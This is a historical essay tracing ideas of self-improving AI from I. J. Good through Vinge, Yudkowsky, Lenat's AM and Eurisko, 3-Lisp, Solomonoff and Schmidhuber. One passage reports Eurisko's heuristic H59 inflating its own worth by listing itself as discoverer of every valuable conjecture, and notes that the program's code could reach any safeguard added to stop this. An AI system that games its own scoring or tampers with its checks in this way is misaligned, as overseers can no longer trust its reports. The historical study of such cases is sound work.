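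Good predicted a later date in his 1965 paper than in the lecture. In the lecture he guessed that, if people managed to build a really useful artificial brain within a century, it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. That puts it between about 1972 and 1989. In the paper he wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century.

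### Successors or self-improvement

Good's main argument was that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and he wondered whether it would be right to dismantle such a machine once it was obsolete. He discussed self-improvement only in response to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine "could gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment".

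So Good did consider a machine that improves itself, but as a way around a difficulty, and the improvement was to come through hardware. By Yampolskiy's test for hardware, this would count as recursive self-improvement only if the machine engineered new types of equipment, and it is unclear from Good's sentence whether he meant that or just more of the existing equipment.

Good comes closest to describing recursive self-improvement in the 1958 lecture, well before he reaches the explosion. He said that an organization with an aim learns if it modifies its procedure in the light of experience, in a way that tends to improve it. The method for making these modifications is also a procedure, which he called "of type II". Learning of type II improves that method, "and so on".

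Samuel's checkers program shows the difference. It was learning in Good's ordinary sense when it adjusted the weights in its formula. Samuel found this learning erratic, so he improved the method by making the program slower to introduce new features. A program that could improve its own learning method in this way would have learning of type II. Good guessed that successive layers of the brain's cortex might correspond to higher and higher types, but he did not connect the idea with machines that design better machines. Combining the two would have given him a system in which improvement feeds back into the process of improving.

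Good's account also lacks the weak starting program of a seed AI. The first ultraintelligent machine would need to be taught, much as a child is, and he expected most of the difficulty to be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape. He thought a baby's first achievement, becoming familiar with objects and sounds, was more remarkable than anything it does later. But teaching would change only the strengths of the machine's connections. People would design the machine and choose its parameters by trial and error. In Good's argument, it begins to design machines only after it has surpassed people at everything, whereas a seed AI would have to contribute to its own design long before that.

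Good's machine also does not inspect its own code, as a seed AI must. Good expected the first machine to depend largely on a neural network, whose abilities lie in a huge number of connection strengths rather than in instructions that someone wrote for a purpose. In the lecture he suggested that people might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. Such a machine could be highly intelligent and still understand its own workings no better than its makers did.

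The paper describes the dynamics of growth only with the word "explosion". Good went slightly further in the lecture, where he said he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size", so there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he expected to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

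This resembles the bottleneck and sharp rise that Yudkowsky predicted in 1998, but Good's reason was that machines below the critical size are of little use. He did not consider how large each improvement must be to keep the process going, which was Yudkowsky's condition for his Transcend Point.

### How the argument could have reached Yudkowsky

The most likely intermediary is Vernor Vinge, who presented his essay on the Singularity at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He used the term for the point at which the creation of superhuman intelligence makes old models of the future useless. *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version of the essay that winter.

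Vinge quoted Good's definition and argument almost in full, then added a sentence about the twentieth century and the last invention from the paper's conclusions, some forty-five pages later. He wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In Vinge's view, a machine of this kind would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. The criticism is a little unfair, since Good had mentioned extermination in 1958 and wrote in the 1965 paper that the human race might become redundant, though he did not dwell on either possibility.

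Vinge also expected greater-than-human intelligence to produce still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale", a claim about the pace of improvement that Good's argument lacked. He supported it mainly with an analogy. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they try things out in their heads, and he thought machines that could run such simulations much faster would make a comparable leap.

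Yudkowsky knew Vinge's work well. He used Vinge's term in the title of his 1996 page, "Staring into the Singularity", and when he announced the page he promised it would convey the "utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human", one of Vinge's main themes. He mentioned neither Vinge nor Good in the announcement. The page itself is harder to use as evidence, because the oldest version that a reader commenting on *Timeline of Major Eliezer Yudkowsky Publications* could find was updated in 2000.

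By 1998 Yudkowsky explicitly acknowledged Vinge's influence, describing *Singularity Analysis* as guesses about life "after Vernor Vinge's Singularity". Its argument about how an AI would improve itself replies to More and uses Eurisko as its precedent, without referring to Good. *The Plan to Singularity* also introduces its plan to build a seed AI without appealing to Good.

None of this shows that Yudkowsky had read the essay in which Vinge quotes Good. Yudkowsky's letter of March 2000 is the most informative text here because it covers the history of the word "Singularity". He credited Vinge with the first use of the term in writing about the future, and quoted a passage from *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories. For the idea that more intelligent minds are better at increasing intelligence, he cited the opening pages of Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*.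 So he had a source for this idea other than Good's paper and Vinge's essay.

Vinge also reports in the essay that von Neumann had used the word "singularity" for a coming break in human history. Yudkowsky does not mention this in his letter, which is slight evidence that he did not have the essay in mind. But he may have left von Neumann out because Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technological progress.

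Good's paper was available in print throughout, so Yudkowsky could have found it in a library. An electronic transcription by Robert J. Bradbury is dated 13 September 1999, with a last change on 14 November. The transcription may have made the paper easier to find, but it cannot be the source of the idea of seed AI, because "Coding a Transhuman AI" had come out a year before the transcription was created.

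It therefore cannot be shown that Yudkowsky read Good directly before 2000, and it remains unclear which of his texts first named Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, does name him, and its summary credits him with proposing that machines would become "smart enough to make themselves smarter". That wording makes Good's idea sound closer to seed AI than his main argument was, since he had mostly written about machines designing other machines.

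Yudkowsky quite likely knew of Good's work indirectly by 1998, given how closely he followed Vinge. But Vinge's essay would have given him only part of what Good wrote. Vinge did not quote Good's remark about a machine that improves itself, which comes in the paragraph after the passage Vinge quoted.

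## Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, 1976 to 1984

In 1958 Good described a kind of learning that improves the method of learning itself, but he did not try to build it. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to build it with a program called Eurisko, which he conceived in 1976 because his previous program, AM, had stalled. Eurisko used heuristics to make discoveries, and it could apply those heuristics to one another, so it might discover better heuristics.

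### How AM got from sets to numbers

Lenat conceived AM in reaction to a program he had written as a student, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), by the journalist George Johnson, who interviewed him. The earlier program was made of about a hundred small "experts" that cooperated to write other programs. Lenat wrote out the conversation they would need to have to produce one well-known AI program, and gave each expert exactly the facts it needed for its part. The experts produced that program but could do nothing else. Lenat decided that knowing the target had made the task too easy, so he would write a program for elementary mathematics that had no target.

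Lenat wrote AM, short for Automated Mathematician, for his 1976 doctoral thesis. He gave it 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and union (combining two sets into one). AM stored each concept as a frame, which is a record with named slots. One slot held the concept's definition, another its examples, and another a number rating how interesting it was. Most slots started empty, and AM was designed to fill them in.

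AM kept an agenda of possible tasks, such as finding examples of equality, and rated each by the reasons for doing it. It repeatedly took the task with the highest rating and ran the heuristics that applied to it. A heuristic could fill in a slot, create a new concept or add tasks to the agenda. The thesis lists 243 heuristics. One was to look for examples of any concept AM was exploring, and another was to make a concept more general if it had very few examples.

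These two heuristics were enough to take AM a good part of the way from sets to numbers. Each concept's definition was a small Lisp program that tested whether an object was an example of the concept. The definition of equality for lists was roughly that two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the rest of one list is equal to the rest of the other. AM tried out the definition and found hardly any examples, since two lists picked more or less at random are seldom identical. It therefore put the task of generalizing equality on the agenda.

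An easy way to generalize a definition is to delete one of its conditions. Once the condition about first items is deleted, the program removes items from both lists one at a time without comparing them and returns true if both lists run out together. It now tests whether two lists have the same length, which is most of what AM needed for the idea of a number.

Johnson recounts that AM moved from there to arithmetic. Union led to addition, and addition to multiplication. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, and reversing multiplication gives a number's divisors. Another was to look at extreme examples, such as numbers with very few divisors, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes. AM then conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way, and that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.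 It based these conjectures on examples and did not prove them.

### Why AM stalled

After about 200 discoveries, AM began to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

Lenat thought AM stalled because its heuristics no longer suited its concepts. He had written them for sets, but AM was now working on numbers. People learn new rules of thumb when they move into a new branch of mathematics, but AM could not. Samuel's checkers program had stalled in a similar way because it was limited to his list of features.

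To test this explanation, Lenat added some heuristics about numbers by hand. The share of good concepts rose only slightly, which is rather weak support. He later came to think that much of the trouble had other causes.

### Heuristics that work on heuristics

Lenat's remedy was to store the heuristics in frames as well. AM already had heuristics about when to generalize a concept, when to specialize it (make it narrower) and when to raise or lower its rating. If a heuristic is another concept, these apply to it too.

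*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes discovery as a cycle of gathering examples, noticing patterns, forming and testing hypotheses, and defining new terms. AM had followed this cycle, and Lenat added two steps for Eurisko. The learner must occasionally derive new heuristics from its experience and, more rarely, change how it represents what it knows. In an earlier paper, *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", meaning that a good heuristic is one that would have saved the learner trouble if it had been available sooner.

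For several years the plan did not work. In *EURISKO* (1983), his main account of the program, Lenat wrote, "Time after time, the results were terrible." Each heuristic had one slot for its conditions and one for its actions, and either could hold more than a page of Lisp. Changing one symbol in a page of code usually breaks it, so Lenat gradually divided the code among dozens of smaller slots. One held a quick check of whether the heuristic might apply, another held a slower check of whether it did, and another held whatever it should print at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and small changes began to produce heuristics that made sense.

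Eurisko rated the worth of its frames from 0 to 1,000, and it could score a thing separately from the frame that described it. In a space-combat game that Lenat gave it, the energy gun began with a worth of 500 as a weapon. This fell to 100 because ships could carry enough armour to be safe from energy guns, so ships that relied on them lost. The frame's own score fell from 500 to 400 because Eurisko had spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and had found nothing useful. Other things being equal, Eurisko chose heuristics with a higher worth over their rivals.

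Lenat followed one heuristic, H12, through the whole cycle. H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic was to generalize any operator with a record of success, so the program put a task to generalize H12 on its agenda. H12's quick check joined its conditions with AND, which triggered a further heuristic when the program reached that task. The program then made a copy of H12 that used OR instead. The copy passed the quick check much more often, because one condition was now enough. But it passed the slower check no more often than H12 did, and the quick check took about as long as before, so the change only added false alarms.

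Eurisko deleted the copy and then created several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic, another was never to generalize a quick check, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. Since most of these were probably too sweeping, Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it worked. The rule about AND and OR became permanent, as did a variant of the rule about quick checks.

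This goes further than Waterman's poker program, which always revised its rules by the same procedure. Eurisko's procedure for revising heuristics consisted partly of heuristics, and the H12 episode changed that procedure. The improvement was small, because the new rule prevents one kind of bad change but doesn't help Eurisko find good ones.

This kind of feedback was also slow. Lenat had deliberately not distinguished heuristics about heuristics from other heuristics, but Eurisko defined the distinction itself and kept it because its records showed that heuristics usually took much longer to run on other heuristics than on ordinary concepts. Lenat found this unsurprising, since testing a new heuristic may mean using it to create a dozen concepts and then testing each of them, which takes about ten times as much work as testing a single concept.

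### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game with a national tournament for designers of space fleets. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on up to 100 ships. Lenat counted about 50 choices for each ship, each with about ten options, which makes roughly 10<sup>50</sup> possible designs for a single ship. Battles involved little skill, and the better fleet usually won, so a computer could compare two fleets by simulating a battle between them.

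Lenat had never played the game. He added 146 concepts to Eurisko by hand to describe its rules, and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to those most human players would bring. Eurisko changed this fleet at random and had the versions fight. After each battle, it compared the two fleets and proposed several rules, each of which would have predicted the winner. It checked these rules against records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each obeyed one rule and broke the others, and had those fight. The surviving rules limited which changes it tried next.

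Patterns soon appeared, such as the advantage of more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour. The most general rule was to choose a nearly, but not quite, extreme value. Eurisko used 1,300 hours of computing time in all. Johnson puts the number of battles at about 10,000, which would mean an average of about eight minutes each.

The fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, 75 of them of one type, which was slow and heavily armoured and carried many small weapons. *Hobby Pages* (2025), a Traveller enthusiast's website, counts 90 of the 96 as hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap to build.

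Eurisko came across some of its best ideas by accident. In one simulated battle, a poor fleet lost everything except a lifeboat, which was so small and agile that the enemy missed it round after round. Eurisko made it a rule to include one such ship in every fleet. A general heuristic then led it to search for something that could destroy such a ship. It eventually found a design that was slow, unarmoured and nearly useless against anything else, but had the best possible guidance computer and one enormous, easily aimed gun.

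At the tournament, held in California over the Fourth of July weekend, a typical battle began with Eurisko's 96 ships against an opponent's 20. After one exchange of fire it was 81 against 15, after two it was 70 against 11, and after four it was 46 against one. Eurisko's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, and the later ones gave up within a round or two. In the final, Lenat pointed out that if he began to lose, the rules let him send out only the ship that nobody could hit, repair the rest behind it, and start again. His opponent realized this too and surrendered.

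The organizers changed the rules for 1982, banning repairs among other things, and Eurisko won again with a nearly opposite fleet of very fast, unarmoured ships. According to Lenat, they then told him they would end the tournament if he entered and won in 1983, so he withdrew.

Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40 percent. Each morning he went through the night's results, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He said the program had come up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, that he had recognized the importance of the rest, and that neither could have won alone.

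Some people think 40 per cent is too generous. In the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, one commenter points out that Lenat had an interest in promoting his software, and another suspects that automating the dice rolls and bookkeeping explains much of the success. The opening post suggests that any program that simulated enough battles might have found a winning fleet.

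This has some merit. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, which *Hobby Pages* reckons would also have beaten all the conventional ones. But the game's designers had used a computer too. Their linear programming model, which finds the best value of a formula under a set of constraints, had convinced them that about twenty giant ships were best. So having a computer was not enough, though a model of that kind does not simulate battles. To see what the heuristics contributed, one would need to know how well random changes alone do in the same 1,300 hours, and Lenat reported no such comparison for Traveller.

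The 1982 win is better evidence that the heuristics mattered. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament, which would have been too little time to design a winning fleet in the first year. Many of the 1981 designs were now illegal or useless, but the more general heuristics still worked. The rule about nearly extreme values quickly led to a ship with practically no defences, and that ship decided the final. Eurisko had apparently learned something from the first version of the game that saved time in the second. But Lenat had also had a year to learn, and he does not separate the effect of his own learning from that of Eurisko's.

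### Circuits, mathematics and simulated evolution

Lenat considered Eurisko's work on three-dimensional computer chips its other main success. The program combined regions of semiconductor and metal into small devices, worked out what each did, and checked whether that was useful. It quickly reinvented several standard components, including a common type of transistor, because they were short expressions in the language Lenat had given it for describing devices. James Gibbons, the Stanford engineer who advised on the project, soon decided that these descriptions were too low-level, and the group switched to describing paths of conduction. Heuristics about symmetry then led almost at once to a simple device that computed two logical functions at the same time, which became the basic building block of the group's chip designs.

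This took about ten times as much computing as designing the fleets, and about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. Some of the interesting ones were impractical, such as a memory cell that Johnson says would have been most efficient on the surface of a Möbius strip.

The results in mathematics were much weaker. With fifty heuristics, Eurisko could do most of what AM had done with 243. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, and seven were useful new kinds of slot. For example, Eurisko found that multiplying numbers was fast and factorizing them slow, and concluded that anyone who needs an inverse even once should look for a fast way to compute it. But it found "no powerful new heuristics" specific to sets or numbers, which were what AM had lacked. Lenat suggested that the field was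 too well explored, or that he had represented it too traditionally.

In another experiment, simulated animals competed and the fittest produced mutated offspring. Random mutation produced almost no progress. Progress became rapid when heuristics recorded which changes went well together, so that an animal with thicker fur might also get more fat and smaller ears. This is the closest Lenat came to reporting a comparison with and without heuristics, though the simulated world was very simple.

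### What Eurisko could change in itself

Eurisko also worked on Lisp, the language it was written in. Lenat gave it frames for 200 common Lisp functions and for about half of its own, so it could examine and edit parts of its own code. Lisp has a fast test of equality, EQ, which checks whether two expressions are the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, which compares their contents. Eurisko conjectured, correctly, that anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL. It then replaced EQUAL with EQ in various places in its code. A few of these changes were improvements, but most were bugs, because two separate copies of a list are EQUAL but not EQ.

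Eurisko edited its own source code and occasionally improved it, but it had little information about what the code did. Its programming experiments succeeded only on functions that Lenat had divided into slots. Each slot held a small piece of code of a known type, such as code that creates new concepts, and the type roughly indicated the code's purpose and the form it should take. An ordinary block of Lisp provided no such information, and Lenat found that almost any change to it would break something. Friedberg's learner had had the same problem with its random instructions.

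The program's main loop chose a topic, then a task, then a heuristic, and reviewed the result at each level. Lenat put this loop in frames as well, so that Eurisko could redesign it, but the attempts "always resulted in bugs". He attributed the failures to the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Eurisko did make smaller changes to its own organization. When the agenda for games grew long, it moved the Traveller tasks to a separate agenda, then merged the agendas again days later when it ran out of things to try. It also created new kinds of slot. Once some circuits had hundreds of parts, for instance, it replaced the single slot for parts with separate slots for gates, wires and so on. Lenat thought changes like this would be among the most important in the long run.

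Because Eurisko could change so much, it could also fail in a new way. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see why it was so good. They watched it closely and found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko raised the worth of heuristics credited with discoveries, so H59's worth kept rising although it discovered nothing.

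This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not modify it. Samuel had also had to prevent learning from changing one part of his scoring formula. Lenat started with far fewer restrictions but eventually added one for much the same reason. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on open-ended AI, describes such heuristics as parasites that captured "the very criterion that scored them".

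Another heuristic rated all machine-created heuristics as terrible and directed Eurisko to delete them. That heuristic was one of the first Eurisko deleted.

Eurisko changed its own rules and had some limited ability to extend its representation and patch its code, but it did not redesign itself as the definition of seed AI requires. Its main loop and its basic operations for combining and altering concepts stayed as Lenat had written them, though he hoped that it would one day find new operations. The biggest improvement in its ability to create heuristics came from dividing their code into small slots, which was mostly Lenat's work over six years. Eurisko contributed to this only late on, when it began to define new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

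### Why the programs worked, and whether they had

By 1983 Lenat had a different explanation for AM's success and failure, which he developed with the computer scientist John Seely Brown in a 1984 paper, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They argued that AM had really been exploring small Lisp programs rather than mathematics. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, partly because John McCarthy designed it that way, so common mathematical ideas have very short definitions in it. A small change to one of these definitions often gives another useful idea, as when equality turned into sameness of length. Lenat admitted that this explanation made AM's success look "much more like a fluke".

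The same explanation accounts for AM's stall. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to half a page of code seldom produce anything useful. It also explains why the first attempts to discover heuristics failed, since Lisp is not especially suited to expressing heuristics and their definitions were long from the start. A discovery program therefore needs a language in which useful ideas are short, and it needs to keep revising that language as its ideas become more complicated.

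This explanation is more convincing than Lenat's earlier one because it covers both programs and fits the small effect of the heuristics he added to AM by hand. It also makes AM less impressive. *Beyond Fixed Representations* infers from it that AM's apparent creativity came partly from the choice of language. The paper concludes that an observer's impression of novelty is not enough, and that researchers should remove parts of such a system to see whether the ability goes away.

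Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna raised a more basic objection in a paper that appeared alongside Lenat and Brown's. They argued that the written account of AM was too unclear for anyone to know why it worked. Lenat's thesis presented AM as a very simple control loop with a list of separate heuristics, but its details showed that some heuristics depended on what others had just tried. The thesis was also vague about several important steps, particularly how AM altered its Lisp definitions.

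Lenat agreed with their general point about standards of reporting and conceded many of the details, including that the 243 heuristics in the thesis were really about 150 pieces of code, some of them very large. He maintained that he had described the control loop correctly but the heuristics inadequately. He also said that the steps they found obscure, in which AM wrote and tested small Lisp programs, were a fundamental source of its power. That rather strengthens their case, since it means the least clearly described part of AM was one of the most important.

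All this makes it difficult to say how much the heuristics contributed to AM's discoveries, though it doesn't show that the discoveries were faked or that Lenat had fed the program the answers. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, called AM a success as a display of interesting behaviour but "a methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up experiments to explain its successes and failures. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, was still careful to write that the program "appeared" to have made spectacular progress.

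Ken Haase, then at MIT, was more sympathetic in *Discovery Systems* (1987). He noted that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed. He gave Lenat credit for going back to explain what went wrong, which he thought unusual at a time when most AI projects were forgotten after a handful of examples. Haase rebuilt much of Lenat's work in his own program, Cyrano. *lets reimplement eurisko*, a LessWrong post, reports that Haase claimed to have improved on Eurisko, that Yudkowsky disagreed, and that there had been almost no other follow-up.

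### Cyc and the recovered code

Lenat moved on from Eurisko in 1984. The program could work in many fields, but someone had to supply the basic concepts for each one, as he had done with the 146 for Traveller. According to LessWrong, this limitation led him to begin Cyc, an attempt to write down millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge in a form a computer could reason with. He hoped to connect Cyc to Eurisko eventually, to give Eurisko general knowledge to draw on. He worked on Cyc for the rest of his life.

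Lenat never released Eurisko's code, and he later said he had not kept a copy of either program. He died in August 2023. That November, a programmer noticed that Lenat had named AM's files in his thesis and told readers which ones to take if they wanted to "steal" it. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public* that a search for those names led to Lenat's old directories in a public archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. Stanford University Libraries' *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory Records* describes the underlying collection as backup files from 1972 to 1990. Lenat's directories, which were password-protected until his death, contained AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller.

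Another programmer soon got Eurisko running "with almost no changes" in a revived version of the Lisp system for which Lenat had written it. This shows that Eurisko existed outside Lenat's papers, but it does not yet confirm the results. The instructions that seveno4 published in *EURISKO* explain how to load and start the program but do not report what it finds.

AM's state is less certain. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame warns that one of AM's main files is much newer than the others and that an older version may be needed. Even a successful run might not exactly reproduce the program the thesis describes.

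The fleets would be the most interesting thing to reproduce, because a rerun could compare Eurisko with and without its learned heuristics and help show whether 40 per cent was fair. In 2024, players discussing the find in *eurisko lives* were still waiting for the Traveller files, which the people working on the code had promised to release later, and no such comparison seems to have appeared since. The Eurisko found at Stanford also may not be the version that won. Lenat designed the fleets on Xerox machines, and someone who later worked with him on Cyc remembered that he had kept a copy of his system running on one of them for three years. That copy is probably lost.

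## Other theories of self-improving programs, 1982 to 1995

Lenat stored Eurisko's main loop as data so that the program could redesign it, but the changes always caused bugs. At MIT, Brian Cantwell Smith was working on the more basic problem of how to let a running program examine and change the process that runs it. He called this ability reflection in his doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), and built 3-Lisp, a version of Lisp that had it.

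### A program with access to its own interpreter

A program called an interpreter runs a Lisp program by reading and executing one expression at a time. The interpreter keeps a record of what each name currently stands for (the environment) and what remains to be done with the result of the current step (the continuation). Lisp programs could already read and rewrite their own text, because Lisp stores programs in the same form as data, but they could not access the interpreter's records. A program could not determine, for instance, how long it had been working on a problem or what had caused it to start the current procedure.

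3-Lisp let programmers write reflective procedures. When a program calls one, the procedure receives the expression the interpreter was about to process, the environment and the continuation. It can inspect and alter these, then resume the program. Suppose a program searches for a record through many nested procedures and finds it. Normally each procedure would pass the result back to its caller. A 3-Lisp program can instead save the continuation before the search, then discard the current one and use the saved one to return the result directly. Some languages have a built-in command for this, but Jim des Rivières of Xerox PARC showed that a 3-Lisp programmer could add one in a few lines. His paper *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (1983) also explains how a real machine can run such a language.

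Smith wanted programs to be able to examine the interpreter in the same way as anything else, so the interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program. Another copy of the interpreter runs it, a further copy runs that one, and so on without end. A finite machine can manage this because almost all the levels only run the interpreter's standard code. Des Rivières called such levels boring. With an ordinary program, every level above the first is boring, and a conventional machine can run the program directly. A program that adds its own code to the first level needs one real copy of the interpreter between itself and the machine, and a program that adds code to the second level as well needs two. If the machine turns out partway through to have too few copies, it can start again with one more, although this would be very slow.

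Smith had 3-Lisp working a few weeks after he decided to build it, in February 1981, but he took about ten times as long to explain why it worked.

Smith thought a program could have access to its interpreter without understanding it. In his thesis he warned that "the mere ability to reason about the reasoning process" would not magically make a system powerful. He also argued that all self-knowledge depends on a theory. A 3-Lisp program receives a description of itself in terms of environments and continuations because Smith chose a theory of Lisp that uses them, and a different theory would have produced a different description. Neither description would include a procedure's purpose, which a program needs to know before it can improve the procedure.

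3-Lisp also had no way to make statements. A program can set x to 3 or test whether x is 3, Smith wrote, but "we cannot say that x is 3". A 3-Lisp program therefore could not record a belief about itself, such as the belief that its method for checking capacitors is too slow. Smith wanted a language in which a system could describe its own reasoning as well as control it. He had spent most of the previous five years trying to specify one, called MANTIQ, and he presented 3-Lisp as a first step.

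Smith's most useful point for self-improvement is that a self-model has to be connected to the thing it models. He imagined falling out of a canoe and working out that he should have leaned downstream. That conclusion would be useless if he could not remember what he had been doing before he fell, or if he paddled the same way next time. Any general-purpose computer can simulate itself, but changing the simulation does not change the computer. Minsky had said in 1966 that a self-improving program would need a model of itself and a way to tell when a change had made it better. Smith worked out what such a model would need in order to affect the program, but 3-Lisp had no way to judge a change. It would have given Eurisko a more orderly way to reach its main loop, but would not have helped it choose what to do there.

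### Solomonoff's route to infinity

Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the Dartmouth study of 1956, was more interested in how fast AI would progress. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) set out a series of milestones. The next would be a general theory of problem solving, which he thought was probably 2 to 25 years away. Within another five or ten years, he expected a machine that could usefully work on improving itself and one that could read almost any English text. Machines with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science would follow a few years later.

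Solomonoff therefore expected useful self-improvement to begin before human-level AI, as Yudkowsky later did. He knew it had not begun yet. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Lenat had been unable to get Eurisko to devise good heuristics for itself.

His mathematical model starts later, when there are enough human-level machines to equal the whole community of computer scientists. It has two quantities, both set to 1 at the start. One is *c*, the size of the research community, counting people and machines together. The other is *x*, the computing power that a dollar buys. People spend a fixed amount each year on new machine researchers, and *R* is the size of that spending: at *R* = 1, a year's money at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the human community has. The first equation is

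dc/dt = Rx

which means that the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper. The second is

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

which means that the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size 1 would double the computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the rate he saw in 1985. Combining the equations gives

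dc/dt = A(c<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, doubling a large community makes it grow four times as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. At ten times its original size, the community doubles in about seven months, then in three and a half, and the infinitely many doublings from that point on take about fourteen months in total. Solomonoff calculated that *c* would reach infinity after 4.62 years if *R* is 1, 11.11 years if it is 0.1, and 21.51 years if it is 0.01, so cutting the spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long.

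He also estimated roughly when the infinity would come. He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. After forty years of prices halving every four years, they would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make *R* equal to 0.1, and the infinity would come about eleven years later.

The infinity depends in particular on the assumption that *A* never falls. As in the argument from Yudkowsky's letter of March 2000, every doubling takes the same amount of research, here four years' work by a community of size 1. If each doubling took twice as much research as the one before, the second equation would become d(ln x)/dt = Ac/x, and the two equations together would give ordinary exponential growth. With *R* at 0.1, the community would settle into doubling about every five years and never become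 infinite. If the research needed rose more slowly than that, growth would still reach infinity, but later.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity either. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations no longer hold, and that the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and beyond the next few, the only basis for expecting it to continue was "a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years.

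That estimate is less cautious than it looks, because it requires the equations to hold almost to the end. In the model, the community reaches 100 only about six weeks before the infinity. By then a dollar buys more than 8,000 times as much computing as it did eleven years earlier, an improvement that would have taken over fifty years at the old rate.

The machines in the equations also never become more intelligent. People buy more of them, and the machines' research makes further machines cheaper. In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff came closer to the idea of growing intelligence. He suggested that one machine with many times a human's capacity would achieve much more than an equivalent number of separate researchers, because its parts could share everything they knew, whereas people can only talk to each other. But he did not add this to the model, and he never returned to the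 self-improving machine among his milestones to ask how quickly it might change. His paper is the clearest early account of why research by machines might speed up without limit, but he wrote much less in it about programs that rewrite themselves.

### Learning how to learn

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a student in Munich, wanted a system to improve its own methods of learning. He argued in his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (Schmidhuber, 1987), that no small set of learning methods could suit every subject, so a system would have to learn its methods too. It should treat every problem as at least two, the second being to improve its strategies for the first. Improving strategies also takes strategies, which the system can improve in turn, and Schmidhuber saw no reason to stop at any level. Good had described much the same thing in 1958 as learning of type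 II "and so on", but Schmidhuber tried to design a system that did it.

One of his designs applies genetic programming to itself. Ordinary genetic programming breeds from the programs that do best at some task, altering and combining their code by fixed rules. If those rules are programs too, a second level can breed them, keeping the ones that produce good offspring. A third level can breed the programs that the second level uses, and so on. Each added level multiplies the computation required, because to test one rule for altering programs, the system has to breed a number of programs with it and test each of them. Lenat had run into the same problem when Eurisko tested heuristics on other heuristics.

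Schmidhuber also wrote a small language that could refer to and extend itself, and put it under pressure to become organized. He reported a few results but admitted that they showed no concrete case of self-reference, and that the available computers were clearly too weak to make one likely. He described the thesis as more of an inspiration than a practical guide.

In slides for a talk, Schmidhuber (2017) called the thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". It was more of a design than Good's remarks, which he describes in the same slides as informal, but it demonstrated less than Eurisko had. In the H12 episode, Eurisko produced a rule about how to change rules, tested it and kept it. The thesis names Eurisko and Haase's Cyrano as sources of ideas.

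Schmidhuber's next proposal was for neural networks. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The network learns by changing its weights, but a fixed procedure outside the network normally determines the changes. Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) described a network that could determine its own weight changes.

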